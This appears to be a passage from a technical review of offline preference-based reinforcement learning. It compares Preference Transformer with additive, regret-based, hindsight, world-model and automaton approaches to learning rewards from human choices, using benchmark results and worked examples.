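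Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. If the reward is constant, for example, IQL weights the recorded actions about equally, so it roughly imitates all of them. This works well when the recorded behaviour is good. Half the behaviour in walker2d-medium-expert comes from an expert, and the policies trained with Kim and colleagues' three reward models all scored between 108 and 111 on it. A dataset like this is therefore a weak test of which reward is best.

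Preference Transformer nearly matched the task reward on locomotion, but a high score alone doesn't establish that it learned what the labellers wanted.

It doesn't explain the AntMaze gap in the 2023 paper, however. The agents learned from the same recordings with the same algorithm, so if the reward made no difference, they should have scored about the same. On antmaze-large-diverse, agents scored 5.88 with the MLP reward, 19.63 with Preference Transformer's and 44.38 with the task reward, so bad rewards clearly do harm there. The original MLP reward was worse for training agents, but the later results suggest that the problem was its training or implementation rather than the plain sum.

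Even a real gap in the agents' scores doesn't show which model describes people better. Hejna and Sadigh point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged but shifts the agent's value estimates. Two models could therefore predict people equally well and still train very different agents. The direct test is how often each model correctly predicts choices it wasn't trained on, which Kim and colleagues do not report.

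### Beyond D4RL

Choi and colleagues built new datasets on which wrong rewards should be easier to spot. The datasets come partly from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as closing a box or opening a drawer. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses them to compare several reward models, including its own method, Search-Based Preference Weighting.

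That method needs one expert demonstration as well as people's choices. For each step $t$ of a labelled segment, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. It then turns the distances into weights and uses them in the score:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad S = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

The number $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. At $\tau = 0.7$, the best setting in the paper, a step that matches the expert exactly has about 2.7 times the weight of a step at a distance of 0.7 from the expert. With a very large $\tau$, all the weights are equal, and the method becomes the ordinary MLP reward model.

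These are the average success rates over eight Meta-World tasks, calculated from the paper's results for each task:

| | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
| Search-Based Preference Weighting | 62% | 69% |

Preference Transformer beat the MLP on only one of the eight tasks with 100 labels and on two with 200. On a sweeping task it never succeeded, while the MLP succeeded 40% of the time with 100 labels. The paper attributes this to the transformer's greater complexity, which fits the worry that a flexible model needs more data.

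The paper describes a separate experiment with "real human" feedback, so a program probably labelled the pairs in the main comparison. If so, the labels followed a plain sum, and the MLP was the right model for them. The comparison would then count against the idea that a transformer learns better-shaped rewards in general, but it would show little about how people judge. The human experiment did not include an MLP. With 200 labels per task, Preference Transformer succeeded 19% of the time at closing a box and 39% at sweeping an object into a hole, while Search-Based Preference Weighting reached 56% and 70%.

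The new method's success is some evidence that uneven weights help, even when rewards are Markovian. The 2023 paper lacks this comparison between equal and uneven weights with everything else fixed. But the new method's weights also add information from an expert, which could explain the gain whether or not people weigh moments unevenly.

The paper also objects that Preference Transformer's weights are hard to interpret, because the model learns them only from choices between whole segments. This is a fair concern, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. Its plot compares the true reward with the learned rewards, not the weights. The plot also comes from the box-closing task, where Preference Transformer succeeded less than 1% of the time in the main comparison, so it is poor evidence of what the weights mean when the model works.

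The same plot does show a weakness in the plain sum. The MLP's rewards are almost flat across the segment, so they barely distinguish the important steps from the rest. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem on two tasks with a simulated walker. Rewards learned with the additive model bunch together in the middle of the range, and agents that use them do much worse than agents that use the true reward.

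Yang and colleagues keep the plain sum, in which every step of a segment counts equally. They first train a network on unlabeled recordings to learn which states tend to follow each action. They then use people's choices to find a single direction in this learned representation for the agent to aim for. They report that this beats earlier offline methods on a range of control and manipulation tasks, often with far fewer labels. So the flat rewards may be due more to learning from a few hundred choices than to adding up the steps.

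## Other accounts of what the sum leaves out

People may be judging how good the agent's decisions were, or how things turned out. Neither requires a reward that depends on history, so evidence against the plain sum isn't automatically evidence for Preference Transformer.

### Judging decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues argue that a segment's summed reward ignores where the agent started and where it ended up. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second segment, but the first has the higher sum because only the second includes a penalty for touching the wall.

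Their alternative is regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and then following the best policy. The difference, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is called the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment adds up these shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

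The negative of the regret then replaces the summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, so its best possible total is −5. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away. Both segments earn −2, so the additive model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. After segment A the agent has three steps left, for a total of −5, so its regret is 0. After segment B it has seven left, for a total of −9, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose A about 98% of the time.

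Regret also separates a good decision from good luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The regret account assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task, and that they ignore lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

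### The delivery game

To test the model, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for an ordinary move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants recruited online learned the rules by playing, with rewards shown as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

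Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could calculate regret and summed reward for every segment and check which predicted people's choices better. Regret did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

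In a second analysis, which compared pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the segment that did more to improve the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward within the clip, at least in this game. However, the researchers told participants to maximise the van's total earnings, which may have encouraged them to think about where it was heading. The study also didn't test a history-dependent model, so it supports regret over the plain sum but can't show whether regret is better than Preference Transformer.

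With about 180 or more human preferences, both models led to near-optimal policies when used to train agents, but with only 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. These results include a second batch of segment pairs that the researchers collected solely to improve the additive model's results. Without that batch, the additive model did worse than choosing actions at random.

Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret would always identify the best policies, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes would not. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has equal chances of earning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better, with an average of 0.5, but if the possible gain were 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better. Someone who always chooses the segment with the higher sum ranks the three outcomes the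 same way in both cases, so their choices can't reveal which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the possible gain is 11 and the safe one when it is 9, whatever the outcome. Inconsistent choices can help the additive model here, because how often people choose one outcome over another helps show how much better it is.

### When advantage passes for reward

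In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what a reward model learns when people judge by regret but its designers assume a plain sum of rewards. They point out that both models of preference add up one number per step with equal weights. The training procedure is therefore the same, so the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which its designers treat as a reward.

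This mistake can be harmless. In the example with the goal, the network would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, and an agent that maximises these numbers still walks to the goal. In general, the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so the agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking the best action. Learning may even be easier, because the immediate reward identifies the best action. This could explain why the additive model often works well in practice even if it describes people poorly.

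The argument relies on the network learning the advantages accurately. If errors make the learned advantages around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent can gain by repeating the loop instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues recommend a simpler approach: skipping reinforcement learning and choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

The regret model still gives every step equal weight, but it sums optimal advantages instead of rewards. The optimal advantage depends only on the current state and action, so an MLP can learn to prefer segments in which a robot heads towards its goal, as long as the state contains the necessary information. On AntMaze, a preference for such segments can conflict with the benchmark's summed reward without depending on history.

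Regret doesn't solve the earlier example with the key and the treasure, however, because the two segments also have equal summed advantages.

### Judging steps by what follows

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the value people give to a step depends on what comes after it. The score of a segment is still a plain sum, but each reward now depends on the next $k$ steps as well as the current state and action:

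$$S = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t \mid \text{the next } k \text{ steps}).$$

They illustrate the problem with a gamble. Betting leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In the training data, winning is preferred to playing safe in two comparisons and to losing in one, and playing safe is preferred to losing in one. Winning is therefore much more common in the labelled segments than it would be in practice.

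The additive model can fit these choices in many ways. For example, it can assign a reward of 1 to betting, 1 to reaching the good state, −3 to reaching the bad state and 0 to both steps of the safe path. The totals are then 2 for winning, 0 for playing safe and −2 for losing. This is the right ranking, even though betting has a higher immediate reward than playing safe. Gao and colleagues trained the additive model 500 times on this data. It predicted every label correctly each time, but in almost half the runs it gave betting a higher reward than the safe action.

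An agent that plans ahead may still choose correctly. With the rewards above, betting has an expected total of 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.6, so the agent should play safe. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but they claim that a reward that favours the right action immediately is more robust and makes learning easier.

Their method gives betting a separate reward for each outcome, such as 1 if a win follows and −1 if a loss follows. It averages these rewards over the likely futures before training the agent: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The safe action keeps its reward of 0. The average no longer depends on which future occurred, so the reward is Markovian and the method avoids Preference Transformer's problem of giving a history-dependent reward to an agent without memory.

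For robots, listing every possible future is impractical, so the method first trains a network on the unlabelled recordings to compress the next few steps into a short code. A second network learns which codes are likely after each state and action. To label a step, the method samples 20 codes and averages the rewards. These futures come from the recorded behaviour, so if the recorded agent usually wastes a good opportunity, the action that created it may get a low reward, even though a more skilful agent would benefit from that opportunity.

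A reward that depends on the future can also distinguish the two segments with the key, because the treasure follows the key only in the segment that people prefer. So even a preference that depends on the order of events doesn't have to come from a reward that depends on the past.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods using human labels and IQL, with their own versions of the MLP and Preference Transformer. The last two rows are for the pen-twirling task:

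| Dataset | MLP | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 64.3 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 86.3 | 78.7 | 104.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 69.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 90.8 | 102.2 | 108.9 |
| pen-human | 14.1 | 11.2 | 70.9 |
| pen-cloned | 13.8 | 11.9 | 33.1 |

On the four locomotion datasets, the new method averages 90.0, compared with 80.6 for Preference Transformer and 77.7 for the MLP. Most of the new method's lead over Preference Transformer comes from hopper-medium-expert, where Preference Transformer's standard deviation was about 28 points, so the locomotion results are only moderate evidence. As in the other retests, a well-trained MLP comes close to Preference Transformer on these tasks.

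The gap on pen-human is much larger than the noise. But simply imitating the segments people preferred scored 36.4 there and 31.1 on pen-cloned, far above both the MLP and Preference Transformer. Those two baselines seem to have gone badly wrong, possibly for a reason other than their failure to consider the future.

The default $k$ is also only five steps, or 0.15 seconds in the locomotion clips. That is long enough to see a foot land badly, but hardly long enough to see the "overall outcome" that Gao and colleagues believe people judge. Longer futures improved results up to a point and then made them worse, probably because they were harder to compress accurately. The method's gains may therefore come partly from what it learns from the unlabelled recordings, not only from a better model of how people judge.

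### Borrowing importance from a world model

Preference Transformer learns which steps matter from the labels alone. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* gets this information from a world model, a transformer that predicts what will happen next. The method treats the attention each step receives as its importance. It assumes that people concentrate on the moments that best summarise a clip, and that these moments are also the most useful for predicting what follows.

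The method keeps a Markovian reward and an unweighted sum, but adds a second training objective that pulls each reward towards its share of the segment's total:

$$\hat r_t \;\to\; \alpha_t \sum_{t'} \hat r_{t'}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the importance of step $t$. If a segment's rewards add up to 10 and the importances of its three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the targets are 1, 2 and 7. Many reward functions can explain the same few choices, and this objective helps select one. One weakness is that all the targets in a segment have the same sign, so if a robot does something very good and then something very bad, the objective pushes both rewards toward the same sign.

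In tests where the agent practised and received new labels as it learned, the method reached an average normalised success rate of 66% on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 53% to 56% for four earlier methods. On three locomotion tasks, it achieved 59% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 48% to 55%. Spreading the total evenly over the steps worked about as well as the basic method without redistribution, which suggests that the attention weights contributed to the gain. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20% of the labels wrong than the basic method did with perfect labels.

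The paper acknowledges that different people may focus on different things, and that its approach assumes the states important to the world model are also important to people. The experiments can't test either point, because a program produced the labels by adding up the benchmark's reward. They do provide evidence that the extra objective helps a network recover that reward from few labels, but they don't include a comparison with Preference Transformer.

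### Preferences that no Markovian reward fits

These three alternatives leave the agent with a Markovian reward, but for some preferences no such reward is adequate. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) identifies the conditions under which a sum of rewards can represent preferences over whole paths. If preferences are memoryless, meaning roughly that past events don't change which future someone prefers, each step needs a reward and a factor that multiplies all later rewards. A plain sum requires a stronger condition, additivity. The multipliers can make order matter. For example, if picking up the key doubles all later rewards, a treasure worth 1 counts for 2 after the key and 1 before it.

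History can matter even when someone's goals are simple and reasonable. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves for each day the agent has to wait. A day of work is worth 0.3, but loses only 10% of its value per day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

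| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same calculation and plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

To follow the best plan, the agent must remember that it has already played. No Markovian reward can make this plan better than all the others, because with a Markovian reward there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Here there is only one state, so that policy treats every day the same.

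Pitis proves a more general result. Three requirements can't always hold together when objectives are discounted at different rates. The combined preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, the agent must be indifferent between two options that are equally good on every separate objective, and the preferences must not change merely because time has passed. The first two requirements fix the weight of each objective. But from today's point of view, tomorrow's play counts for 0.5 of its value and tomorrow's work for 0.9, so their relative weights change when tomorrow arrives.

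The solution is to add one number per objective to the state. If the agent remembers the weights 0.5 and 0.9, tomorrow it values working from then on at 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 and playing once more at 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.68, so it sticks to the plan. A designer would probably want the agent to respect this dependence on history, which isn't a bias like the preference for a painful episode that ends well. But it is unlikely to explain many choices between three-second clips, which are too short for differences in patience to matter much.

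### Testing a ranking

Drago and colleagues start from a person's ranking of whole paths, without assuming that a reward underlies it. They assign each path a utility, a number from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best that preserves the ranking. They choose these utilities and a Markovian reward together to minimise the squared difference between each path's utility and its summed reward. A Markovian reward can represent the ranking exactly if and only if the smallest possible error is zero. When it isn't zero, the error determines the bound on the agent's loss described earlier.

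In the earlier example where an agent can take a key and then try a chest, suppose someone ranks doing both first, then taking only the key, then trying only the chest, then doing neither. Rewards of 0.6 for the key and 0.4 for the chest fit this ranking, with totals of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Now suppose someone prefers doing both to doing neither, but prefers doing neither to doing only one. If doing neither has a total of zero, the key and the chest must each have a negative reward, but their sum must be positive. No Markovian reward can produce this ranking unless the state records whether the agent took the key.

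So a preference that involves two events needs a history-dependent reward only if the events combine in a way that a sum can't reproduce. But the test requires a list of every possible path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with their length, so researchers can't apply it directly to 100-step clips of robots.

The theory also allows for pairs of paths that a person can't compare, perhaps because one is faster and the other safer. A single number for each path can't represent this, since any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Drago and colleagues instead use several utilities, where a person prefers one path to another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Finding the smallest number of utilities that works is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Preference Transformer gives each segment a single score, so, like the additive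 model, it can't represent incomparable segments.

Even a complete ranking may not determine the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy leads to the best or the middle of three paths with equal probability, while another leads to the best path 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time. If the paths are worth 4, 2 and 0, the policies average 3 and 3.2, so the second is better. If the worst path is instead worth −2, the ranking of the paths stays the same, but the second policy's average falls to 2.8 and the first is better. A more flexible reward model can't solve this problem unless the labels also indicate how strong people's preferences are.

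### Preferences from an automaton

If designers know which past events matter, they can track them explicitly. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) does this with an automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. In one task, an agent in a dungeon must use a key to open a chest, take the sword inside, find a shield and then defeat a dragon. The automaton records which subgoals the agent has completed.

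The automaton also replaces the human labeller. A program scores each path mainly by the number of subgoals completed in the right order, using the distance to the next subgoal to break ties, and labels the higher-scoring path as preferred. The reward network learns from these preferences, with the automaton's current state as an extra input. The agent receives this state too, which makes the reward Markovian, like the extra bit in the example with the key and the treasure.

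Alinejad and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one that learns the reward once and one that keeps updating it as the agent improves. In four grid worlds, both versions often learned more efficiently than agents with hand-written rewards or rewards taken directly from the automaton. In two further tasks, one with a warehouse robot and one with a simulated car collecting items on hilly terrain, both versions beat all the alternatives.

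Somebody has to write the automaton, which Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for large environments. They suggest learning it from demonstrations or from descriptions in ordinary language. For a task like the dungeon, where the rules are known, an automaton seems a better choice than Preference Transformer, because it can store information about the key for as long as necessary and pass it to the agent. Preference Transformer is more useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't specify which earlier events made it good.
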